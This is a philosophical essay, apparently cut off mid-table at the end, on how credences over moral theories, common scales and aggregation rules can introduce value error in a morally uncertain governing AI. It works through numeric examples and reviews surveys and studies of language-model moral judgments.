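# Credences, common scales and aggregation rules as sources of value error in a morally uncertain AI

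## What the safeguard is and what it asks its designers to supply

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about ordinary facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know everything relevant about the tax's effects: people alive now would be somewhat poorer, and people in the future would be better off. They still don't know whether to pass the tax, because they don't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of the living.

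A governing AI, meaning an AI system whose decisions settle policy for a whole society, would meet the same difficulty. Its designers have to give it something to pursue, and they can get this wrong. A value error is a difference between what they build the AI to pursue and what is worth pursuing.

The safeguard is a common proposal in which designers give an AI several rival moral theories instead of one, attach a degree of belief to each, and have the AI choose policies in light of them all, so that one mistaken theory does not settle everything. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a "parliamentary approach to alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the right things, and "parliamentary" means that rival moral theories hold seats, roughly as parties do. The approach is appealing partly because people are poor judges of their own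 certainty. In research that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and there is little reason to expect moral convictions to be more reliable.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect such a handover and in many cases favour it, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished an AI that governs society from one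 that completes a task such as driving a car. Anyone who defends or opposes the idea of a governing AI needs some view of how badly its values could go wrong.

### Why a small value error could be costly

An AI that is nearly right about what matters may still produce a society that falls well short of the best possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), suggests that the value of a society may behave like a product of many factors (happiness, autonomy, diversity and so on) rather than a sum. In a product, one score near zero brings the total close to zero whatever the other scores are, whereas in a sum a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another.

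In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. In the general version of the model, each of N factors independently takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expected average is 0.5 however many factors there are, while the expected product is (1/2)^N, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile has a product of only 0.034, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile.

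The people living with the flaw may not notice it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of beings in constant bliss who have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This future is excellent if wellbeing consists only of good experiences, but it lacks nearly everything of value if wellbeing also requires things like knowledge and friendship.

How far this supports worry about small errors depends on what "small" means. An AI that scores 0.95 on each of five factors still achieves 0.77 of the possible value, so being slightly wrong about everything is not ruinous unless there are very many factors. Omitting one factor entirely is ruinous, and it is a small mistake only in the sense that one line is missing from a long specification. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but an AI that acquired all its values in one process might well get them right or wrong together. If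 the five factors rose and fell in perfect step, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times the figure under independence.

Moral views also differ in how wide a range of futures comes close to the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if that range is narrow and "easygoing" if it is wide. On an easygoing view, a society of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people living on or near Earth is close to ideal. But if value is proportional to the resources used well, that society achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible, since even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion.

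The two philosophers conclude that most plausible views are fussy, partly because the easygoing ones have odd consequences. On one easygoing view, a future whose enormous goods and evils exactly cancel out is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it nearly ideal. This is a problem for the view, though many people will find it easier to accept than the claim that a hundred billion happy lives fall almost entirely short of the ideal. Because the designers of a governing AI are unsure which moral theory is true, they are also unsure how bad a value error would be.

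### Theories, scores and credences

A moral theory here is any view that ranks or scores the available options by how right or good they are. It can be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, or a position on a single disputed point, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The option set is the set of options available in a given decision, and the AI must pick exactly one. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and credences over a complete list of rival theories sum to 1.

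Some moral theories only rank the options, without measuring how far apart they are, and some leave certain pairs of options uncompared. The arithmetic below needs theories that also compare the sizes of the differences between options. Such a theory might imply, for instance, that the step from the worst option to the middle one matters twice as much as the step from the middle one to the best.

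Where the numbers exist, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is its average score across the theories, with each theory weighted by its credence:

EC(A) = p₁ × s₁(A) + p₂ × s₂(A) + … + pₙ × sₙ(A)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i and sᵢ(A) is the score of option A on that theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the largest sum. It is the best-known of several competing aggregation rules, which are procedures for turning credences and scores into one ranking of options.

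MacAskill and colleagues use a medical case to argue that a decision-maker should average across moral theories rather than follow the likeliest one. Susan, a doctor, has a patient who is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition completely but kills a patient who has the second; another drug does the reverse; a third almost completely cures both. Susan should clearly give the third, although she knows for certain that it is not the best drug for whichever condition her patient has. In the moral parallel, one option is slightly wrong on both of two rival theories, while each of the other two options is permissible on one theory and extremely wrong on the other. A decision-maker who follows the likeliest theory will never choose the slightly wrong option, however reckless the alternatives are.

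They add an argument for treating moral and factual doubt alike. Suppose Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual matter, or about which experiences make something a person, a moral one. It would be strange if her decision about eating chicken depended on which kind of doubt she had. Averaging by probability is the standard method for factual doubt, so they take it as the default for moral doubt too.

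It seems reasonable to assign credences to moral theories, even though a moral theory is necessarily true if it is true at all. The same holds for mathematical claims, and people can still bet sensibly on those. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. This defends the use of credences but leaves open whether scores from different theories should be added together. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the formula only where the theories share a common unit.

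### One decision, two answers

A hypothetical decision shows why that condition matters. A governing AI must decide what its society does with a large stock of newly reachable resources, and it has three options. Expand uses all of them to support as many good lives as possible. Preserve leaves them untouched and keeps society at its present size. Mix develops some and protects the rest, leaving people a choice about how to live.

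The designers have given the AI three theories. On the total-welfare view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so more good lives are always better. On the bounded-value view, value has a ceiling that the existing society already approaches, so growth adds little and risks much. On the rights view, a policy should be judged by how well it respects people's claims to run their own lives, and Mix does this best. The table gives each theory's scores, with the same scores in brackets rescaled so that the theory's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1.

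| | Credence | Expand | Mix | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-welfare view | 0.48 | 100 (1) | 60 (0.6) | 0 (0) |
| Bounded-value view | 0.42 | 0 (0) | 7 (0.7) | 10 (1) |
| Rights view | 0.10 | 0 (0) | 10 (1) | 2 (0.2) |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | | **48** | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, rescaled scores | | 0.48 | **0.68** | 0.44 |

With the raw scores, Expand gets 0.48 × 100 = 48 and nothing from the other two theories. Mix gets 0.48 × 60 + 0.42 × 7 + 0.10 × 10 = 32.7, and Preserve gets 4.4, so the AI expands. With the rescaled scores, Mix gets 0.48 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.68, Expand gets 0.48, and Preserve gets 0.44, so the AI mixes. The credences and the content of every theory are the same in both calculations.

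The content is the same because a theory of this kind has no fixed unit or zero. If s is a correct set of scores for a theory, so is k × s + c for any positive number k and any constant c. Multiplying the total-welfare scores of 100, 60 and 0 by 3 and adding 50 gives 350, 230 and 50. In both sets, and in 1, 0.6 and 0, Expand beats Mix by two-thirds of the margin by which Mix beats Preserve, so nobody who holds the total-welfare view could accept one set and object to another.

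Adding a constant to one theory's scores doesn't change the ranking in the sum either, since it raises every option's total by the same amount. But multiplying a theory's scores by a number greater than 1 has the same effect on the final ranking as raising the credence in that theory. In the raw table, the total-welfare scores span 100 points and the other two sets span 10 each. Weighting the raw scores by the designer's credences and adding them up therefore gives the same ranking as using the rescaled scores with credences of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, even though the designer set the credence in total welfare at 0.48.

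Some normalisation, a rescaling that lets scores from different theories be added or compared, is therefore unavoidable. Even leaving the numbers unchanged is a choice of scale. Rescaling every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 is one possible rule, but nothing so far shows that it is the right one.

The same sensitivity appears in a less tidy example. Moorhouse and MacAskill split credence evenly between three utilitarian views, which judge outcomes by wellbeing and differ here over whether value has an upper or a lower limit. They compared a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option had a 90% chance of the comfortable society of a hundred billion, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option had a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When they treated the difference in value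 between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on all three views, the ambitious option came out far worse than extinction. It came out much better than the cautious option when they matched the scales by comparing the views in pairs.

### The regress claim

The safeguard's designers must supply a list of theories, a credence for each, a common scale and an aggregation rule. They can misspecify any of these, either by setting an input wrongly or by using a model that leaves out the truth. If the correct moral theory is missing from the list, for example, no adjustment of the credences will give it any weight.

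The designers could treat the inputs as uncertain too, for example by giving the AI credences over several possible scales and having it average the results. But then they would need a list of scales, a credence for each, and a rule for averaging. Each method for handling uncertainty raises uncertainty about that method, which creates a regress. Philosophers already discuss a version of this regress for individual agents, and Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that AI designers face a similar one. She considers the existing strategies for stopping it either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes a new one.

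People who raise the regress against the safeguard may mean either of two things. The input claim is that designers must supply the safeguard's inputs and can get them wrong, and that any method they use to set those inputs needs inputs of its own, which they can also get wrong. The futility claim is that a governing AI with the safeguard is therefore no better protected against value error than one built to pursue a single theory.

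The example is enough to establish the input claim, but the input claim does not imply the futility claim. To infer futility, a critic needs the further premise that mistakes in the new inputs are likely and harmful enough to cancel whatever the safeguard gains. That premise is quantitative, and it can be true for some inputs but not others.

With every theory on the 0-to-1 scale, the AI chooses Mix, whereas an AI built to pursue total welfare alone would choose Expand. If the bounded-value view is true, Expand is the worst option and Mix scores 7 out of 10. If the rights view is true, Expand is again the worst option and Mix is the best. But if the total-welfare view is true, choosing Mix loses 40 points out of 100. Even if the designers lowered their credence in total welfare to 0.30 to match the evidence, keeping the other two theories in the same proportion to each other, the AI would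 still choose Mix. With that proportion fixed, it chooses Mix for any credence in total welfare between about 0.13 and 0.65, so the designers can make a large error within that range without changing the decision.

Errors in the scale matter more. If the designers add the raw scores, the AI chooses Expand, as it would have without the safeguard, and keeps doing so until the credence in total welfare falls below about 0.16. The futility claim is therefore correct for this decision and that scale, because the designers could be 80% confident that total welfare is the wrong theory and the AI would still act on it.

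## Listing the moral theories and giving them credences

The resource decision came with three theories and a table of scores. A governing AI will face many decisions that don't come with such a table, so its designers need a scoring function for each theory, meaning a procedure that takes any option and returns a number.

### Turning a theory into scores

To write a scoring function for the rights view, the designers have to decide which claims people have, how a small infringement compares with a large one, and what to do when two people's claims conflict. They would face the same task in specifying the values of an AI that pursues a single theory, but here they have to repeat it for every theory on the list. Dividing credence among several theories offers some protection against picking the wrong theory, but much less against coding the right one badly.

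A single wrong score can change the AI's choice. Mix deserves 7 out of 10 on the bounded-value view, but suppose the designers code it as 2. On the 0-to-1 scales, the total for Mix falls from 0.68 to 0.47 while Expand stays at 0.48, so the AI chooses Expand, which ranks last on the bounded-value view. The switch happens once the coded score drops below about 2.2.

Some researchers use a language model to do the scoring. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that gives every available action a score and a short explanation from each of five moral perspectives, then combines the scores. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used a similar method to build a test of moral judgement. They instructed a model to reason strictly as a utilitarian, a Kantian (who judges acts by universal rules), a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist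 or a contractualist (who looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject). Each persona answered 657 dilemmas, each in two wordings for which the answer "no" led to opposite outcomes.

A persona that applied its theory consistently would have switched its answer between the two wordings. Lee and colleagues excluded the answers that did not switch when they worked out which theories conflicted. Designers who used such a persona as a scoring function could not exclude its inconsistent answers, because the AI would act on whatever score it got.

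Absolute prohibitions are hard to score. Suppose the rights view forbids taking resources that other people have a claim to, whatever the benefits, and Expand breaks this rule. In the raw table, Expand leads Mix by 48 to 32.7. Since the rights view has a credence of 0.10, Mix overtakes Expand only if the penalty on Expand is more than 153 points. The prohibition doesn't determine whether the penalty should be 100 or 200. Any finite penalty also makes the prohibition less than absolute, since large enough benefits can outweigh it. With an infinite penalty, the rights view's verdict would determine the result in every such case, however little credence the view had. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, accept that neither numbers nor rankings properly represent theories built on duties, although their own model gives such a theory numbers.

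Theories that only rank the options cause a different difficulty. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, any numbers in the right order represent such a theory equally well. If the bounded-value view were of this kind, scores of 10, 7 and 0 for Preserve, Mix and Expand would be no more correct than 10, 1 and 0. But the AI would mix if its designers gave Mix a 7 and expand if they gave it a 1. And if a theory leaves some pairs of options uncompared, no scoring function can represent it faithfully, because a scoring function either ranks any two options or scores them as equal.

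### What a missing theory does

Suppose the truth is a fourth view that the designers never thought of, on which any development of untouched resources is equally wrong. On this view, Expand and Mix score 0 and Preserve scores 10. The AI chooses Mix and achieves nothing of value. Mix was a good compromise between the listed theories, but that did not ensure it would be tolerable on an unlisted one. An AI built to pursue the bounded-value view alone would have chosen Preserve and done better than the AI with the safeguard, even though the bounded-value view is also false.

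Adding the missing theory to the list corrects the decision only if the theory gets enough credence. If its credence is q and the other three credences shrink in proportion, then on the 0-to-1 scales Mix gets 0.68 × (1 − q) and Preserve gets 0.44 × (1 − q) + q. Preserve wins only when q exceeds about 0.19. At a credence of 0.05, the AI would still mix and would still lose everything if the fourth theory were true. For an AI that learns, a small credence is still better than none, because later evidence can raise a small credence but not a credence of 0.

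Designers who suspect that their list is incomplete might reserve some credence for "none of the above". This is honest, but the AI can't use that credence in its calculation without scores for the unknown theory, and those scores are unknown too. If the designers give all three options the same score under that theory, the reserved credence does not change the ranking. Any other scores are a guess about what the unknown theory favours.

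Yaacov makes the more basic objection that moral disagreement need not be uncertainty about which single theory is correct, because several conflicting considerations can all be legitimate in the same case. If so, every theory on a list of single-principle theories is false, and a credence of 0.48 in one of them is badly mistaken however the designers arrived at it.

They could respond by listing pluralism as one more theory. It would then need a scoring function that weighs, for example, fairness against welfare in each new situation. Yaacov doubts that weights learned in advance can do this, because careful deliberation often changes how people understand a situation, and the old weights may not fit the new understanding. That's a fair worry about fixed weights. But an AI that has to choose must still rank its options somehow, and a pluralist who thinks some compromises are better than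 others is already ranking them.

### Counting theories

The length of the list also depends on how finely the designers divide the theories. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory, and must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions favour the killing, so her total credence in theories that favour it is still 0.6, but the rival theory is now the most probable one on her list.

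The same thing can happen in the resource decision. Suppose the designers divide the total-welfare view into a version that counts only experiences and a version that also counts satisfied desires, with a credence of 0.24 each. The bounded-value view, at 0.42, then becomes the most probable theory. This split would make an AI that follows the most probable theory switch from Expand to Preserve, even though the distinction between the two versions makes no difference to the case.

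The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides theories far too finely. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but is unsure how much more. The rule splits her view into 98 versions with 1% credence each, so utilitarianism, at 2%, becomes the theory in which she has the most credence.

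Averaging across theories avoids this problem as long as the versions of a theory divide a fixed credence between them and give the options the same scores. The problem remains if the designers see no reason to favour any theory and so give every entry on the list equal credence. The family of theories with the most listed versions then gets the most credence. With three entries, the AI chooses Mix, which scores 0.77 against 0.40 for Preserve and 0.33 for Expand. If the designers list five versions of the total-welfare view and one of each other theory, total welfare gets five-sevenths of the credence, and Expand beats Mix by 0.71 to 0.67.

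### Where the credences could come from

Nobody can observe how likely a moral theory is to be true, so designers have to infer it from something they can observe.

The easiest way for designers to assign credences is to read, argue, and write down how plausible each theory seems to them. The resulting numbers reflect the confidence of a few people who probably had similar educations and work for the same company. MacAskill and colleagues don't offer a better method, and they leave open how much credence each theory deserves. They do distinguish the credences a person actually has from those the person ought to have given the evidence, and designers can easily mistake the credences they have for the ones they ought to have.

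Mistakes in listing moral theories and assigning them credences are hard to detect. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains after a forecast of 70%, but nobody has a record of moral theories turning out true. The best available sign of a mistake is inconsistency, although consistent credences can also be wrong. Two teams that have read the same literature may assign very different credences, or one team may give consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) 0.4 as a whole but a total of 0.6 when it rates each version separately.

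#### Surveys of philosophers

Designers who distrust their own judgement could consult specialists. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the latest PhilPapers Survey, which ran in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean toward several positions, so the results depend on whether one counts everyone who endorsed a position or only those who endorsed no other.

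| Normative ethics | Everyone who endorsed it | Endorsed it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | |

The percentages in the middle column add up to about 118, so they cannot serve as credences without adjustment. The choice of adjustment matters because deontology, the family of theories based on duties and rules, comes ahead of consequentialism on the broad count and behind it on the narrow one. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, concede that the answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that the questions were skewed towards certain traditions. Respondents also wrote in the views that are hardest to fit into a list of theories, namely pluralism (31 respondents) and particularism (23), the view that morality does not reduce to general principles.

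A larger problem is that the survey measures how many philosophers hold a view, not how probable the view is. If every philosopher were 60% confident in consequentialism and 40% in deontology, all of them might report leaning toward consequentialism. A designer who read the result as a credence would then give consequentialism a credence of 1, even though every philosopher's credence was 0.6. Popularity would be better evidence if philosophers tended to converge on the truth. Bourget and Chalmers think it unclear whether they do, so they don't claim that the survey is a guide to the truth.

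The labels also don't determine the scores. In the same survey, 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but only 22% would push a man off a bridge to save five. Many philosophers evidently care about how a death comes about as well as how many people die. The survey has no questions about the views on the designers' list. The total-welfare and bounded-value views could both be classed as consequentialism, and the table doesn't show how to divide the credence between them.

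#### Surveys of the public

A governing AI would make decisions for everyone, so it may seem more appropriate to ask everyone. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus infer credences from people's choices in their 2021 paper *Computer Says I Don't Know*, which Szabo and Modgil cite among attempts to combine the values of different groups. They fit a statistical model that sorts people into a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences. The AI's credence in each class's preferences is that class's share of the population, so a class with 30% of the population gets a credence of 0.3. The method is attractive because the choices also show how each class trades one good against another, which gives the designers scores as well as credences.

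Credences based on population shares measure how common a moral outlook is. In a society where 90% of people approved of slavery, the method would give a credence of 0.9 to outlooks that permit slavery. One can instead defend population shares as a fair way to divide influence among people who disagree, which may be the right aim for a government. But that aim changes what the safeguard does, since an AI that faithfully represents its population will share whatever moral mistakes most of the population makes.

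People's answers also depend on how researchers describe the case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, and wrote variants that kept the available actions and their physical consequences the same. In a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, support for breaking the rule rose by 8.3 percentage points when the variant spelled out the benefits of doing so, by 10.5 when it described the suffering vividly, and by 12.2 when it replaced a stranger with a relative or friend.

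Many moral theories allow people to do more for their children than for strangers, so the relationship may be a good reason to answer differently. Adding "terrified screams" to a case whose victims were suffering anyway is harder to defend as a reason. If two surveys describe the same policy equally accurately but produce different credences, the designer has a practical sign that something is wrong.

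#### Answers from language models

Language models are easy to question, and their training data includes a great deal of moral writing, so designers could ask one which theory is most plausible or infer its credences from thousands of its verdicts on cases. These verdicts show how a model tends to answer a particular prompt after its developers have trained it. Recent experiments suggest that the answers depend heavily on the prompt.

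van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in 11 ways and obtained 129,156 verdicts from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% by which the models disagreed with themselves on repeated runs. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and judged that all of them preserved the original conflict.

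Changing the instructions sometimes had an even larger effect. On unaltered stories, asking for an explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model before the user's text, flipped 22.5%. With no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed. But another model had to turn those free-form replies into verdicts, and people who tried to do the same agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% probably comes from errors in that step.

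Repeating a question is a poor check on whether a model's verdicts depend on how the question is presented. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three repeated runs for 96% of the stories, yet moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either, as four models designed to reason at length before answering still had a flip rate of 19.4%.

Lee and colleagues found a more specific distortion, in which a model favours doing nothing whatever the outcome. In one of their dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for the driver's permission, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Across 218 such pairs, eight models answered "no" both times in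 30% of cases on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%.

Those rates come from deliberately difficult cases, on which the five personas had disagreed. On a random sample from the full pool of 657, the eight-model average was about 17%. The average on the difficult cases again depended on the prompt. It fell from 30% to 14% when the models were prompted to reason step by step, but rose to 57% when they were prompted to first imagine the situation with the default reversed. A designer could make an AI look strongly attached to a theory forbidding active harm, or much less attached, by changing what it is prompted to do before it answers.

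The effect of context is smaller but widespread. Sauter and Schirmer put their altered dilemmas to 22 models, asking about each scenario 60 times with varied question forms and answer orders. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that strongly favored following rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Morally irrelevant details can also affect answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that, in cases with a fairly clear right answer, irrelevant negative text lowered the probability of the moral choice by 5% to 15%, depending on the text.

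Averaging several models' answers might cancel some of these errors, but the evidence on how far models agree is mixed. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes their judgements as broadly convergent, with an emphasis on fairness and minimising harm. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which had models rate the wrongness of short scenes from 0 to 4, found that the models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people. The studies asked different questions, so both results may be right.

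Agreement among eight models would not prove much, because developers train them on overlapping text and with similar methods, so their answers are not independent. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), most of the models tested strongly rejected harming some people to benefit others and strongly endorsed caring about everyone impartially. This combination matched neither the general public's views nor any of the moral theories in the comparison. Designers who based their credences on those answers would have been describing an outlook that was not on their list of theories.

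Asking a model for credences still has one advantage over asking philosophers. Model queries are inexpensive, so designers can reword the questions thousands of times and measure how much the credences change. This test can detect unstable credences, but a stable credence may still be a bad one.

### Credences that change with the option

All of these sources produce one credence per theory, usually from simple invented cases. Szabo and Modgil argue that an AI should adjust those credences to its situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with the fire in only one of these rooms.

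The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Utilitarianism favours the left room, but only because of a forecast about the blockade, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to forecast well. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room and deontology a reliability of 1. They multiply each credence by its theory's reliability, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, then divide both by their sum of 0.46 so that they add up to 1. The credences for the left room become 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology. Both theories are fully reliable for the right room, so the credences there stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

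In general, the adjusted credence in theory t for option x is

cₓ(t) = α × g(x, t) × c(t)

where c(t) is the original credence, g(x, t) is the reliability, and α is whatever number makes the credences for that option sum to 1.

In a second case, the robot chooses between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows good general rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. The left room scores higher on both theories, by 1 to 0 on act utilitarianism and by 4 to 3 on the two-level theory. This time the robot's forecasts are so poor that the three scores based on calculation get a reliability of 0.1. The two-level theory's score for the right room rests on a simple rule about saving lives and gets a reliability of 1.

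| | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | **2.61** |

The robot goes right, although left ranks higher under both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if one option scores above another under every theory, it also ranks above it in the combined ranking. Szabo and Modgil prove that this violation can arise whenever an AI maximises expected choiceworthiness with this kind of adjustment, or with an alternative they define that takes the minimum of credence and reliability instead of the product.

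They regard the violation as harmless because they see it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, although the admission rate for women was higher in each department. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments. The left room scores higher under each theory, but its total depends mainly on act utilitarianism, under which both rooms score low.

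The arithmetic is the same, but the comparison gives the robot little reason to go right. At Berkeley, the weights differed because the two groups of people had applied to different departments. A moral theory's probability of being true does not depend on which room the robot enters. If each theory must have the same credence in both rooms, the left room wins by exactly 1 point whatever the credences are, because it leads by 1 point on both theories. And someone checking whether Berkeley's departments treated women worse would look at the figures for each department, which showed that they did not, rather than at the combined figure.

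If act utilitarianism has no fixed zero, its scores could just as well be 2 and 1 as 1 and 0. The left room now gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 and the right room gets 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.74, so the robot goes left. The extra point adds 0.6 to the left room's total but only 0.13 to the right room's. Szabo and Modgil's result therefore depends on where each theory's zero lies, and many theories have no fixed zero.

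They are still right that the robot shouldn't trust a bad forecast, but it would do better to include the doubt in the scores than in the credences. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the blockade ends soon, and that the insulin would then be worth 0 on both theories. The left room's scores fall to 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the left room gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, while the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot chooses the right room without overriding unanimous theories, because the two-level theory now favours that room. Poor forecasting is a reason to doubt what a theory recommends in a particular case, but rarely a reason to doubt the theory itself. A governing AI whose every major policy depends on a long-range forecast would need to distinguish these two kinds of doubt.

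### How wrong the credences can be

Since no source delivers the right credences, it helps to know how much accuracy the decision requires. Return to the 0-to-1 scales, fix the rights view at 0.10, and let p be the credence in total welfare, which leaves 0.9 − p for the bounded-value view. The totals are:

- Expand: p
- Mix: 0.6p + 0.7(0.9 − p) + 0.10 = 0.73 − 0.1p
- Preserve: (0.9 − p) + 0.02 = 0.92 − p

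Mix beats Expand when p is below 0.73/1.1, or about 0.66, and beats Preserve when p is above 0.19/0.9, or about 0.21. At these break-even credences, the AI is indifferent between Mix and the other option. (The earlier range, 0.13 to 0.65, was slightly different because in that calculation the rights view gained credence whenever total welfare lost it.) The designers' figure of 0.48 could be 0.27 too high or 0.18 too low without changing the choice, so if rewording a survey moved it by 10 or 15 percentage points, the AI would still choose Mix.

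The credence in the rights view could vary even more. If the designers used the PhilPapers figures, treated deontology as the rights view, and ignored virtue ethics and "other", that credence would rise from 0.10 to about 0.51. The AI would then choose Mix no matter how they divided the remaining 0.49.

This tolerance exists because Mix is a good compromise. If Mix scored only 0.45 on both the total-welfare and bounded-value views, its total would be 0.505 for any p, and it would win only if p were between about 0.42 and 0.51. An error of 4 points could then change the decision, and none of the four sources is nearly that accurate. Designers can calculate the range of p over which an option wins before they spend money on surveys. Rough credences are enough if the range is wide, but if it is narrow, designers should distrust the AI's choice or look for a better compromise to add to the option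 set.

The range also depends on the scale. With the raw scores and the rights view still at 0.10, the break-even credences are quite different:

| Credence in total welfare | Choice with 0-to-1 scores | Choice with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Preserve | Preserve |
| 0.03 to 0.16 | Preserve | Mix |
| 0.16 to 0.21 | Preserve | Expand |
| 0.21 to 0.66 | Mix | Expand |
| 0.66 to 0.90 | Expand | Expand |

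The two scales lead to the same choice only when the designers are nearly certain that total welfare is wrong or fairly confident that it is right. For any credence in between, the designers would have to settle how to compare the scores before they could work out what the AI should do, however accurate that credence was.

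## Putting the theories on one scale by statistical rules

In the resource decision, the choice of scale can matter more than a large error in the credences. Designers could choose a scale by taking a feature of each theory's scores, such as the gap between the highest and the lowest, and making it the same for every theory. Philosophers call these rules statistical normalisation methods. They use only the pattern of the scores, so designers can apply the same formula to a theory that counts lives and one that protects rights.

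### Range and variance

Range normalisation gives the worst option on each theory a 0 and the best a 1:

r(A) = (s(A) − min) / (max − min)

Here s(A) is the theory's raw score for option A, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores it gives to any option in the set. The 0-to-1 scores used so far come from this formula. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the rule and called it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". It treats each theory's best available action as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally wrong. The formula can't be applied to a theory that rates all the options alike, because the range is zero, but such a theory has no effect on the ranking.

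Variance normalisation equalises the spread of all the scores, including those between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that it is the best rule of this kind. The formula is

v(A) = (s(A) − m) / σ

where m is the theory's mean score and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The bounded-value view's scores of 0, 7 and 10 have a mean of 5.67. Their squared distances from it are 32.1, 1.8 and 18.8, which average 17.6, so σ is 4.19 and Mix gets (7 − 5.67)/4.19 = 0.32. A negative score only means that an option is below the theory's average.

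| | Credence | σ | Expand | Mix | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
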